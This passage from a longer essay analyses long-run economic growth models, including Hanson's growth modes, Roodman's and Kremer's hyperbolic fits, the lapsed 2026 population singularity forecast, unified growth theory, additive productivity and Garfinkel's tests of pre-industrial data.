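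That explanation implies faster growth later. With Hanson's fitted values, the formula gives a doubling time of about 16 years in 1975 and 12.5 years in 2020. But on Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. De Long's preferred series shows faster growth because it includes a fourfold allowance for improvements in product quality since 1800, but spreading that allowance evenly over two centuries would close only part of the gap. The world economy has not yet come close to doubling every 6.3 years, and its growth has slowed when, under the model, it should have sped up.

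### From past modes to the next one

In the abstract of his final version, dated December 2000, Hanson summarizes the record as two regularities. Each mode multiplied world product by a few hundred, and each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. His forecast assumes that the next transition will resemble earlier ones in both respects. He treats the past values as draws from distributions that do not change over time.

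He estimates the next mode's doubling time by dividing industry's 6.3-year doubling time by each of the three past speed-ups, which gives 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. The date of the next mode is harder to estimate. If industry multiplied GWP by as much as foraging or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasted for as many doublings as the growth of animal brains did, the next mode would arrive in 2072.

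Hanson also tried counting only the doublings of each mode's own term while that term dominated, which moved the dates to 2067, 2075 and 2120. Under the first method, the two human precedents pointed to years that had already passed, so the forecast of a new mode within about a century relies on the second method or on the precedent of animal brains. In his 2008 article, Hanson described the world as apparently "overdue" for a transition. The missed dates could also be evidence against the pattern.

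Such a transition could be hard to see coming. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay that Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, Hanson imagines a world economy growing at 6 per cent a year in 2040 and entering a transition as gradual as the industrial one. In 2041 growth rises by only about half a percentage point, which is within its usual yearly variation. The change becomes noticeable in 2042, when growth reaches 8 per cent. Growth then climbs to 14 per cent in 2043, 50 per cent in 2044 and 500 per cent in 2046.

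Hanson's confidence varied from draft to draft. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), his message announcing the March draft, he wrote that "we should expect" the new mode within a century if modes are comparable. In the draft itself, he called his data questionable and his model vastly oversimplified. By December he wrote only that the historical pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear. He argued that the forecast should not be dismissed for sounding fantastic, since an accurate forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand. This is a fair reply to ridicule, but it gives no reason to expect another mode.

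The forecast was also much vaguer at first. In his June 1998 message *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson expected a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The four-term sum in his May 2000 paper still gives nearly that range, from 0.05 to 4 years. The narrow range of one to two weeks appeared only with the CES model. No new transition had occurred in the meantime, so the added precision came from the choice of formula.

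Hanson's own check favours the sum model, the vaguer of the two. He refitted both models using only data up to 1900 and used them to predict how much output would grow by 2000. The sum model predicted a 35-fold increase, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model predicted 22-fold, mainly because it placed the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Its final doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as in the fit to the full data, and Hanson concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than dates. However, the world has never grown that fast, so agreement between two fits of the same formula cannot confirm the rate.

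### A cascade of modes

If one new growth mode would follow the pattern, the next might too. As an illustration, not Hanson's forecast, suppose that output initially doubles every 15 years, that every mode lasts for eight doublings, which multiplies output by 256, and that each mode grows 100 times faster than the one before.

| Mode | Doubling time | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 55 days | 1.2 years |
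| Second | 13 hours | 4.4 days |
| Third | 8 minutes | 63 minutes |
| Fourth | 5 seconds | 38 seconds |

All the modes after the next one together last less than a week, even if there are infinitely many of them. Output would reach infinity about 1.21 years after the next mode began. In general, if T is the current doubling time, n the number of doublings in each mode and k the speed-up, the whole series lasts

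nT / (k − 1)

The series takes a finite time whenever k is greater than one. If each mode were only twice as fast as the one before it, the series would take 120 years.

Growth within each mode is purely exponential, but a never-ending series of such modes still converges on a finite date, as hyperbolic growth does. Roodman likewise notes that a cascade of Hanson's revolutions would produce a singularity. The steps also imply an average scale effect. The growth rate rises 100-fold each time the economy grows 256-fold, which corresponds to a B of ln 100 / ln 256, or about 0.83. This lies between Roodman's estimate for GWP and Kremer's for population. Over a long enough period, the stepwise and continuous views therefore disagree mostly about what happens between the jumps.

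Finney had suggested such a cascade in 1999. Hanson replied in *Re: Is lifespan following Moore's Law* (1999) that it was "presumptuous" to project dozens of faster modes from roughly four known ones, but probably safe to project one or two. Physical limits would presumably stop the series somewhere. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, his book about copies of human minds running on computers, he said that monthly doubling might continue for a year or two until, plausibly, "something else would happen".

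### How much two transitions can show

In Hanson's CES fit, the human record contains two transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Two cases can establish little about the size of the next speed-up. If speed-ups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard 95 per cent range for the next one, given only the two observed values, runs from a slowdown to an acceleration of tens of thousands of times. Adding animal brains as a third case narrows the range to between about 50 and several hundred times. The forecast's apparent precision therefore depends heavily on comparing economic growth with brain growth inferred from fossil skulls, and Hanson says that brain growth is not obviously growth in world product.

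He also settled on the modes after looking at the data, and he judged the fits partly by eye. He had reasons for each decision, but the regularity doesn't appear under every alternative. The four-term sum fits the record almost as well as the CES model, but its last two speed-ups are factors of about 15 and 4, so a reader who preferred it would see no tendency for new modes to be a hundred times faster.

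The pattern also depends on uncertain prehistoric figures. Finney's message preserves the CES estimates from March 2000, before Hanson replaced the oldest data. They included an earlier human mode that doubled every 1.37 million years, followed by one that doubled every 130,000 years, a speed-up of only about tenfold. After Hanson changed the data, animal brains replaced the earlier human mode, and the speed-up became about 150-fold. The new genetic estimates may well be better than the old speculations, but a pattern based on three speed-ups is fragile if replacing a few uncertain population estimates can change one of them by a factor of fifteen.

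Industry's speed-up is uncertain for a different reason. It exceeds a hundred only if the economy eventually doubles every 6.3 years. With the observed doubling time of 15 years, industry grew about 60 times faster than farming, as Hanson acknowledges in his 2008 article. He then forecasts a doubling time of a week to a month for the next growth mode. Dividing 15 years by speed-ups of 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months, so his forecast seems to start from the 6.3-year doubling time, which the economy has not yet reached.

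These objections mainly undermine the claim that we can use past transitions to estimate how fast the next mode would be. None of them shows that growth is smooth or that no further mode will come.

### What would start a new mode

The equations describe modes that have already taken over but include no mechanism for creating new ones. Hanson suggests that each mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or technological level. Farming may have required enough foragers, and industry enough farmers. In a version of this idea that includes chance, people in a larger economy make more attempts to discover a new mode, so a transition becomes likely once the economy reaches roughly a certain scale. Either version could explain why past modes lasted for similar numbers of doublings.

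Hanson looked for the beginnings of industry in activities that had grown at the new rate before the whole economy did. One candidate was scientific journals, whose number had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He thought this weakly suggested that the new mode was distinguished by networks of specialists, who spread knowledge faster than farmers had spread seeds and tools. But other measures of science doubled every 10 or 20 years, so one can find a match for a wide range of growth rates.

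He looks for a cause of the next mode that would affect nearly every part of the economy. Cheaper energy or manufacturing would not be enough, because each accounts for a small share of spending, whereas wages account for roughly two thirds of income in rich countries. He therefore suggests machines that could do almost all human work and whose numbers could grow as fast as the economy needed.

Finney saw a tension between this view and another of Hanson's essays, which concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even broadly useful technologies such as the computer. If so, a new technology is unlikely to push the economy quickly into much faster growth. Machines that replace labour might be an exception, but the argument for that must rest on how they would work and spread, which the fitted curves don't describe. An explanation based on scale is also insufficient, because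 an economy can grow past any given size even if there is no faster growth mode for it to enter.

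## The view that the acceleration was a single break or has ended

Roodman and Hanson disagree about how growth accelerated, but both see some reason in the historical record to expect more acceleration. Other researchers accept much of the same record but expect no further acceleration. Some think a feedback loop drove the acceleration until the loop stopped working in the twentieth century. Others think growth accelerated only once, when people escaped from subsistence, and that such an escape cannot happen twice. The fall in birth rates is central to both accounts.

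### When output stopped producing people

The demographic transition broke the link between output and population that Kremer's feedback loop depended on. As families grew richer, they had fewer children than they could afford to feed. Output kept rising, but most of the gain went into higher incomes instead of larger populations.

Technology began improving too fast for population to keep up before birth rates fell. Economic gains that would once have supported more farmers went into machines instead. A tractor can do the work of many farmers, but it can't replace the inventions some of them might have made. Total output could therefore stay close to its old path for a while, even as the number of potential inventors fell behind. This would explain why the industrial revolution barely shows on Roodman's graph and why the acceleration later stopped.

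Falling birth rates only partly explain why economic growth stopped accelerating. The timing fits reasonably well, since growth in world population and in world output stopped accelerating at about the same time, in the 1960s and early 1970s. Falling birth rates also explain why the number of potential inventors stopped growing hyperbolically. But that number has still grown a lot, as world population has risen from 3.0 billion in 1960 to about 8.3 billion. If the rate of technological progress were proportional to population, as in Kremer's simplest equation, it would now be nearly three times as high as in 1960. Progress has not sped up in this way, even though a growing share of people work in research. This implies that ideas have also become harder to find, or that each new idea adds a smaller percentage to what people already know.

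### What happened on 13 November 2026

The date that von Foerster and his colleagues gave for the population singularity has now passed. About 8.3 billion people were alive that day, according to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026). Their equation gives 205 billion for the start of the year and an infinite number by mid-November. Even if the singularity is moved to 2032, the end of their margin of error of five and a half years, the equation still gives about 33 billion people today.

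World population stayed ahead of the forecast for decades, even after its growth rate peaked in 1968. The equation gives 2.8 billion people for 1960 and 4.0 billion for 1980, whereas Kremer's series has 3.0 and 4.45 billion. By 1980 the lead was shrinking, because the curve required growth of 2.1 per cent a year and the actual rate was about 1.8 per cent. Population fell behind the forecast around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

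Population now grows by less than 1 per cent a year. The global birth rate is slightly under half its 1960 level, about the reduction the engineers had recommended. GeekWeek's *Data końca świata 2026* (2026) cites a United Nations projection that population will peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline. Growth would then average less than 0.4 per cent a year until the peak.

The failed forecast refutes the claim that population would keep growing faster as it got larger. Demographers had already objected that this was impossible, because doubling times cannot shrink without limit when a pregnancy takes nine months. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the economist Javier Birchenall thinks the engineers' mathematics was sound but that they mistook a passing demographic change for a universal law.

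The failure of von Foerster's population forecast does not refute the ideas feedback loop, in which output supports people or other researchers whose ideas raise output again. His equation contains only population, so it would have failed whether or not larger populations produce more ideas. Kremer's model assumes that they do, and it already allows for the fall in births. Output can still fund more education and research, and machines that did research might restore the rest of the loop. But the fact that a hyperbolic curve described population for centuries is no longer a reason to trust a similar curve for GWP.

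### The singularity as a turning point

The engineers whose forecast failed may have found a real turning point but misjudged its direction. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, argues that a singularity date indicates an inflection point, after which growth slows in the long run. He dates the change to 1973 for both world population and world output. Since then, population has come to resemble a logistic curve, the S-shape that biologists use for other species. The change came half a century before the calculated singularity. Some gap was unavoidable, because growth had to leave the forecast curve before that curve became impossible to follow.

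Korotayev extends the argument beyond economics. He took two lists of turning points in the history of life and humanity, one that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had used and one by the physicist Alexander Panov, and calculated how often they occurred. The frequency rises in inverse proportion to the time left before 2029 on the first list and before 2027 on the second. Each curve accounts for more than 99.8 per cent of the variation. Korotayev thinks the slowdown has already begun here too, whereas Kurzweil expects an explosion of technology.

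The argument is much stronger for population than for the history of life. Korotayev himself criticizes many aspects of how the compilers selected and dated their turning points, and he attributes much of the agreement between the singularity dates to coincidence. A good fit may also arise because people know more about recent events and so tend to place landmarks closer together towards their own time, which can produce a hyperbola even if the underlying pace is constant.

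Demographers can identify what caused population growth to slow, but not from the growth curve, which would look the same up to 1960 whether growth was about to level off for good or only to pause. The view that world output has passed an inflection point therefore needs a theory of why people had fewer children and whether that change also ended the acceleration.

### A single escape from subsistence

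Unified growth theory tries to explain the acceleration and the fall in birth rates together. In the model that Oded Galor and the economist David Weil published in 2000, parents decide how many children to have and how much to educate each one. Two relationships drive the result:

g(t+1) = g(e(t), L(t))

e(t+1) = e(g(t+1))

Here L is population, e is education per child, g is the growth rate of technology, and t counts generations. In the first equation, technology improves faster when the population is larger or better educated. In the second, faster progress leads parents to invest more in education, because educated workers adapt more easily to new methods.

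When the population is small, progress is so slow that education is not worthwhile, and parents near subsistence spend extra income on having more children. Population grows slowly and progress gradually speeds up, much as in Kremer's model. Eventually technology changes fast enough to make schooling worthwhile. Educated children later speed up progress further, which raises the value of schooling again. Above a certain population, the state without education is no longer stable, and the economy moves to one with high education and rapid progress. In the model, this change requires no lucky invention or other outside shock.

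Births first rise and then fall because two effects compete. Higher incomes let families near subsistence raise more children, while the growing value of education encourages parents to have fewer children and school them for longer. The income effect is stronger at first, so population and income rise together. It fades once families are safely above subsistence, and the demographic transition follows. Not every country followed this sequence. French birth rates began to fall before France industrialised.

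The theory makes a good case for a single break because once most families have left subsistence and most children go to school, the same changes cannot produce a second acceleration. It also explains past growth through choices that economists can study separately, such as how parents respond to the value of schooling, so it does not depend on extending a fitted curve.

Yet this single break is in living standards rather than total output. Farming made total output grow much faster, but lasting gains in income per person came only with industry. Galor and Weil's Malthusian era therefore includes both farming and whatever caused it, and their model does not explain that earlier transition. Their account also requires growth to have been slow before industry, and Ben Garfinkel and Victor Yakovenko have examined the early data on this point.

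The theory gives a reason for one acceleration to end, but the constant growth usually presented as its final stage requires a further assumption. Population still appears in the first equation, so technology grows at a constant rate only if population stops changing or if additional people no longer speed up progress. If population declines after 2084, as the United Nations projects, the same equation implies slower progress unless more education makes up for it.

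### Productivity that rises by constant amounts

Even a constant percentage rate may be too optimistic. Economists measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They usually assume that TFP grows exponentially. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that the yearly gain is roughly constant instead. (This is the economist Callum Jones, not Charles Jones.) Their two models are, in simplified form,

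exponential: A(t+h) = A(t)·e^(gh)

additive: A(t+h) = A(t) + bh

where A is the level of TFP and h is the number of years ahead. In the additive model, the percentage growth rate is b/A, which falls as A rises. In Roodman's notation, additive growth has a scale effect B of −1, so doubling the level of productivity halves its growth rate.

Jones and colleagues find that American TFP, set to 1 in 1947, has since risen by about 0.025 a year. This gain was a growth rate of 2.5 per cent at first, 1.25 per cent after forty years, when productivity had doubled, and 1 per cent after sixty years. Economists who assume exponential growth have to explain this slowdown, but the additive model predicts it, because a constant yearly gain is a shrinking percentage of a rising total.

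To test the two models, Jones and colleagues used American data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942 to 1946. At each date, both models estimated the current trend from the data up to that point and forecast TFP ten years ahead. The economists scored each model by the probability it had assigned to the actual result. They began with a 90 per cent probability that growth was exponential and revised it as the scores accumulated. The data were largely inconclusive before about 1970, partly because productivity had sped up in the 1930s. By the end of the period, nearly all the probability had moved to the additive model. Its mean squared error was less than half that of the exponential model, even though the exponential model allowed the growth rate to change over time.

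The comparison for 1950 to 2022 covers 23 countries: sixteen in Europe, plus the United States, Canada, Mexico, Chile, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. The additive model had smaller forecast errors in all but one. Jones and colleagues name Ireland as the exception, although their table of errors shows Greece. TFP in South Korea and Taiwan also rose almost in a straight line, including during their years of "miracle" growth. China's TFP accelerated around 1980 and again after 2000, and the test was inconclusive there.

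An exponential process can look additive by chance over a few decades, but this probably did not happen in the United States. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023), an earlier version of the argument, simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years in which growth was exponential. The additive model outperformed the exponential model by as much as it does in the actual post-war data in only about 2 per cent of these histories, and in 4 per cent of those that happened to include a slowdown.

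These results are strong evidence against productivity that compounds at a constant rate, but they do not establish that it grows in an exact straight line. Jones and colleagues accept that they could not reject a curve that bends upward less than constant-rate compounding would. Under additive growth, income per person still rises by a larger amount each year, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to install more capital. But its percentage growth gradually falls towards zero, whereas the usual forecast is that growth will settle at a constant rate.

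### Breaks in the straight line

The additive model cannot describe all of history with a single straight line. The line for post-war American productivity reaches zero in 1907 when extended backwards, so yearly gains must once have been smaller. Philippon therefore divides the record into periods of constant yearly gains, with breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The growth rates below follow from his estimates, with productivity in 1930 set to 100.

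| Period | Yearly gain | Growth rate at start | Growth rate at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.105 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.46 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 4.18 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

The break around 1930 has the best support. A formal test on American data dates it to 1933, when industry was adopting electricity and the internal combustion engine on a large scale. The evidence for the two earlier breaks comes from British income per person, from which Philippon infers productivity using assumptions he calls "heroic". He has no figures for hours worked, so part of the rise after 1650 may reflect people working more.

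The size of the last jump is also doubtful, because Philippon switches from British to American data in 1930, the year in which he places the break. The yearly gain rises ninefold in his combined series, but in the American data that Jones and colleagues use, it rises only about 3.5-fold between the early decades and 1950.

Percentage growth falls within each period, but each new period starts with a higher rate than the last. From 1650 to 1930, the level of productivity roughly tripled, while the yearly gain rose about fortyfold, or about fifteenfold using the smaller American jump. Growth was additive between breaks but accelerated sharply at the breaks. Philippon's forecast that growth rates will approach zero therefore holds only if there is no further break.

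Constant gains are also compatible with the ideas feedback loop. Kremer's version of the loop still produced acceleration when inventions had a fixed size. Gains stay constant only if the yearly flow of useful ideas does. Research effort has increased greatly since 1930, so each researcher must now be adding less. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the additive model does not explain why.

### Whether steady growth is temporary

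Roodman suggests that modern growth may itself be a temporary deviation, and Philippon's breaks give that reply some support. An economist with Philippon's data could have forecast ever slower percentage growth in 1825, based on 175 years of constant gains, and again in 1925, based on nearly a century of evidence. Both forecasts would have failed within about a decade. Jones and colleagues note that neither of their models could have predicted the change in the 1930s. The current period has lasted more than ninety years, but two completed periods are too few to estimate when, or whether, another break will come.

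Population has also departed from its long-run path before. The Black Death and the plagues that followed it held down England's population for more than a century before growth resumed. A few decades of slower growth might look equally minor in the record a thousand years from now.

The present departure is much larger, though, measured in doublings. Von Foerster's curve implies infinitely many doublings of population between 1960 and November 2026, but only about one and a half have occurred. The cause of the departure is also different. When the plagues receded, families again had more children as their incomes rose. Today, birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer, so further economic growth is unlikely to raise them. For the old acceleration to resume, rising output would have to lead to more researchers, or something that could do their work, without larger families.

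## What the record before 1800 can show

Kremer and Roodman expect growth to have sped up throughout the farming era, as population and output rose. Hanson expects a roughly constant growth rate from the spread of farming until the approach of industry. In accounts with a single break, growth also stayed slow until then. Everyone agrees that growth sped up after 1800, so the earlier record is the best place to look for evidence that distinguishes these views.

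Kremer's figures for the period before 1800 appear to favour steady acceleration, but they are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. They show population growth rising from 0.056 per cent a year just after 1 CE to 0.23 per cent just after 1650, so the growth rate roughly quadrupled while population tripled.

### Where the numbers come from

Ancient China and Rome held censuses, but for most of the world before modern times historians have to infer population from scattered evidence. Many researchers use the figures in Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History*. Roodman quotes their defence of their early estimates: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For the most distant past, Kremer used a coarse series that Edward Deevey published in Scientific American in 1960, which reaches back a million years. *Does Economic History Point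 Toward a Singularity?* (Ben Garfinkel, 2020) traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

Estimates of output require further guesswork. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated world output back to 1 CE, and Roodman took the figure of $400 for subsistence income from him. For ancient times, estimated GWP is little more than population multiplied by the nearly constant income per person that De Long and others assumed. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that the growth rate in De Long's series rises with the size of the economy, with an implied scale effect of 0.5 to 0.75. That range includes Roodman's 0.55, but the agreement is weak evidence because both estimates rely on much the same early population figures.

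The estimates are also far apart in time. The first two in Roodman's series are for 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Calculating one average growth rate for those five thousand years treats growth as steady, but a long standstill followed by a burst of growth would give the same average. In the discussion below Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that historians' ideas about how populations behave often shape their estimates. A growth model may therefore fit such estimates well partly because it matches those ideas.

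### How errors in size become errors in growth

A growth rate depends on the ratio between two population estimates, so a modest error in either can change it a great deal. Kremer's rate for the period after 10,000 BCE implies that population rose from 4 million to about 5 million in five thousand years. If the population had started at 3 million, it would have grown more than twice as fast as he calculated, and if it had started at 5 million, it would not have grown at all.

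The population estimate for 1 CE matters most because researchers compare growth before that date with growth after it. The table uses Kremer's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 545 million in 1650 throughout, and only the figure for 1 CE changes.

| Population in 1 CE | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Doubling time, 1 CE to 1650 |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2,070 years | 730 years |
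| 170 million (Kremer) | 1,850 years | 980 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 1,500 years |
| 340 million | 1,560 years | 2,420 years |

On Kremer's estimate of the number of people alive in 1 CE, population doubled almost twice as fast after that date as before. Raising the estimate by half removes most of the acceleration, and doubling it turns the acceleration into a slowdown. Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, accepted that an error of this size was quite possible and that the estimates for 1 to 1500 CE therefore provide little information. But Kremer's estimate could also be too high, in which case growth accelerated more than his figures suggest.

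### Garfinkel's test

In what he called a hobby project, Garfinkel tested the hypothesis that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. His main alternative was that growth changed once, in the centuries around the industrial revolution.

He pointed out that a test on the full record can't distinguish between these hypotheses. Suppose population did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew by exactly 2 per cent a year. Growth would have changed only once, but a regression of the growth rate on population would still show a positive relationship, because population was larger during the period of fast growth. A single jump could therefore have produced Kremer's finding that growth was faster when population was larger across the whole record.

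Garfinkel therefore fitted the equation

growth rate = a·P^b

to the older population estimates, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later observations one at a time. Here P is population and b corresponds to the scale effect B. Using the data up to 1700, he obtained a range for b of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This rules out strictly hyperbolic growth (b = 1) but not exponential growth (b = 0). The estimate became clearly positive only when he included data from about 1750 onwards.

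The result depends on how much weight each observation gets. When Garfinkel weighted observations by the length of time they covered, b was clearly above zero for most of the period, but mostly because of the single interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, which roughly covers the beginning of farming. Without that interval, b again became clearly positive only around the industrial revolution. He also fitted whole curves to the data. From 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before industry, an exponential curve fitted better than a strictly hyperbolic one. When he included 10,000 BCE, both fitted about equally badly.

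Garfinkel concluded that a one-off change around the industrial revolution is at least as consistent with the evidence as a long hyperbolic trend. The regression gives only limited support to constant growth, though, because its range of −0.2 to 0.5 includes both no scale effect and one nearly as strong as Roodman's. Garfinkel considered many of the data points close to armchair guesses and did not think anyone should infer much from them either way.

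### Whether the scale effect is positive

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had focused on the wrong value of B. Growth accelerates towards a singularity whenever B is greater than zero, so rejecting B = 1 does not rule out acceleration. Roodman suggested that "Was Kremer (1993) wrong?" would have been a better title for Garfinkel's work if the question was whether B equals 1.

He also asked for an explicit account of the errors, because any curve fits any data if an unspecified error term can absorb the difference. Standard statistical tests assume that errors are independent, and a model with the wrong shape usually violates this assumption by missing in the same direction several times in a row. Kremer had checked his errors for such patterns. Roodman thought Garfinkel's example of a single jump did not address this point, since a smooth curve fitted to a jump should leave a visible pattern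 of errors.

Garfinkel agreed that B > 0 was the more important hypothesis. He explained that he had started with B = 1 and only partly revised the document, because some of his archaeological evidence was too crude to distinguish a small positive B from zero. He also said that a necessary condition for consistency with hyperbolic growth is that the estimate of b should not be significantly below 0.5, given accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a realistic treatment of random shocks. His own regression had an upper limit of about 0.5, so even with its cruder treatment of shocks, the result is borderline rather than a clear failure.

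Garfinkel and Roodman disagreed partly because they had different purposes. Garfinkel mainly wanted to test Kremer's explanation of the industrial revolution, which implies that growth had been speeding up long before it. That test depends almost entirely on pre-industrial data. Roodman wanted to forecast, and Garfinkel accepted that a forecaster has no reason to throw away the better data from recent centuries.

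Christiano questioned whether the early millennia contain much information. He expects acceleration to depend on how many times output has doubled, not on how many years have passed. By Kremer's figures, population doubled only about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1650. If he is right, a long period without clear acceleration is weak evidence against a rising trend, because it includes few doublings.

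They also disagreed about which hypothesis to favour by default. Christiano preferred continuous acceleration because it needs fewer adjustable parameters than a series of exponential modes. He added that people take such modes seriously largely because of a traditional belief in revolutions, and that this belief is no better founded than the population figures Garfinkel dismissed. Garfinkel replied that simplicity should count for less when foragers, farmers and industrial societies lived so differently. Among the alternatives to hyperbolic growth, he favoured a messier one than Hanson's, in which growth within each era followed no simple curve but stayed below a rough ceiling that rose when the way of life changed.

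### Evidence from charcoal and genes

Archaeologists can estimate past populations without relying on historians' guesses. They radiocarbon-date human remains, charcoal and other deposits from a region and count how many belong to each period. More deposits suggest more people, but researchers have to correct the counts because older deposits are more likely to have decayed or disappeared.

Many of the graphs that Garfinkel examined show population growing suddenly, then levelling off or even declining. The archaeologists often attribute the spurt to the start of intensive farming in the region. In the millennia with these spurts, population grew about as fast as historians think it grew between 1 and 1500 CE. If these estimates are right, population had grown that fast before, and growth came in bursts instead of speeding up steadily.

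Christiano had several doubts about this reading. Simulated histories with smooth acceleration and random shocks also produce spurts and plateaus, and two curves joined at a well-chosen date will fit almost any of them. He suspected that researchers had dated "intensive" farming by looking for the point at which population took off, in which case farming would seem to explain every spurt. People who change their way of life may also leave different amounts of charcoal and rubbish, so deposits can jump even when population does not. Garfinkel could not rule out these problems and thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon series are almost useless for this question. He had worked from published graphs and had not run statistical tests on them.

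Roodman liked this part of the investigation best. He thought it suggested that the agricultural revolution, like the industrial one, brought distinct accelerations in different regions. Those accelerations could still add up to a fairly smooth global curve if farming took hold at different times in different places.

Genetic evidence is harder to use. Geneticists estimate an "effective" population size from the diversity of genes, and Garfinkel had hoped it would rise and fall with the number of people alive. But a commenter pointed out that if one tribe with better farming wipes out another and spreads over its land, the total population may grow quickly while genetic diversity falls. Garfinkel agreed that the genetic series are probably weak evidence of total population growth. The same problem may affect the genetic estimates Hanson used for the earliest humans.

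### A change of pace around 1700

The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted the record with an equation that allows early growth to be nearly exponential and later growth to accelerate. He used population estimates from a Dutch historical database called HYDE for the years up to 1799, from the organisation Gapminder for 1800 to 1949, and more recent statistics for the years since. His equation for the growth rate is

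growth rate = (1/T)·(1 + N/N_B)

where N is population, T is a fixed time and N_B is a fixed population. When N is much smaller than N_B, the second term hardly matters and growth is nearly exponential. When N is much larger, the growth rate is almost proportional to population, as in von Foerster's equation.

Yakovenko finds that one set of constants describes the whole period from 10,000 BCE to about 1700. T is 2,800 years, which gives an initial doubling time of about 1,900 years, and N_B is 390 million people. Growth was close to exponential until 3000 BCE and then gradually sped up. About 200 million people would be alive today if the early exponential growth had continued, and about 800 million if growth had kept following the gradual acceleration.

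The form of his equation implies a scale effect that rises with population, equal to N/(N + N_B) at population N. This gives about 0.01 in 10,000 BCE, 0.5 in 1191, when the fitted population reached 390 million, and 0.6 by the end of the seventeenth century. Under these estimates, Roodman is right that B was positive before industry, but for most of the farming era it was so small that constant growth is a good approximation. Between 10,000 BCE and 1693, population rose about 130-fold, while its growth rate rose only about two and a half times.

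In Yakovenko's fit, the constants change around 1693. For the same population size, the number of people added each year roughly quadruples. Growth soon becomes almost strictly hyperbolic, and extrapolating the curve gives a singularity in 2030. Yakovenko therefore rejects von Foerster's assumption that one hyperbola covers all of history, and instead combines a mild continuous acceleration with a definite break.

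He attributes the break to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, and supports this by showing that population and atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion from 1700 to 2000. The date is a problem for that explanation because, as Garfinkel told Christiano, coal did not matter much for growth until the nineteenth century. Population could have begun to grow faster around 1700 for other reasons and people could have started using coal later, which would produce a similar correlation. The change of data source did not create the break, since that change came in 1800. But the population figures from before and just after 1700 are rough estimates too, and a new series made from similar evidence can't remove the uncertainty in the old one.

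Yakovenko's forecast shows that a close fit to past data does not guarantee an accurate prediction. He expected the population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, but the current estimate is already 8.3 billion. The comparison is not quite fair because he used World Bank data, which run slightly below the United Nations figures. Still, the United Nations projects that the population will keep growing for more than half a century.

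### Where Roodman's model misses

Roodman tested whether his model could fit the history of GWP without a break. He simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE and found that actual GWP mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated values. The fit is close partly because he had chosen the model's constants to match that same history.

Predicting each observation from earlier ones is a harder test. Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated growth from then to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated this for other dates, each time using only earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the earlier data by then included some of the rapid growth of the industrial revolution. The four values since 1990 were all low relative to the simulations.

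If the model were right, the 14 results would be scattered evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. The chance that any three given results would all land in the top tenth is one in a thousand. Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier pattern implies. He had urged Garfinkel to look for this sort of repeated error in one direction, and it counts against his own smooth curve.

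He found that large changes to the ancient figures barely move the explosion date. This does not answer the objection, because the date depends heavily on modern data, as the effect of using yearly figures after 1950 showed. A model can therefore give a stable date even if it describes the centuries before industry badly.

### Britain, China and the causes of growth

Garfinkel leans towards a break for reasons independent of any population series. The prominent economic historians he had read, including Joel Mokyr and Robert Allen, describe the industrial revolution as a change in how growth worked. In Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Research and industry then began to reinforce each other, and the process spread to other countries.

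Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions, although China was about as advanced and had perhaps thirty times as many people. This counts less than it seems to against the idea that more people produce more ideas, because Kremer's model doesn't predict which country will industrialize first. Christiano regarded the gap between Europe and China as random variation, because shocks in models like Roodman's can shift a take-off by about 500 years.

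Earlier surges that faded are harder to reconcile with a steady build-up of inventions. McEvedy and Jones estimate that China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty. Garfinkel mentions an estimate that China produced as much iron and steel around 1000 as Europe did in 1700. Yet historians generally think that China was not close to its own industrial revolution around 1800. Much of its growth in the meantime came from new crops, reclaimed land and larger markets. Maize and potatoes from the Americas also explain much of the rise in both Chinese and European population after 1500. These crops arrived partly because ships had improved, but their arrival could happen only once, so the rapid growth of those centuries is poor evidence for a general law.

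Christiano objected to explanations with many causes. Garfinkel had listed changes in energy, transport, education, law, attitudes and research. If these changed independently, their effects would be spread over time and growth would speed up gradually. A sharp break requires them to change together, and Allen's chain of causes is one attempt to explain why they did.

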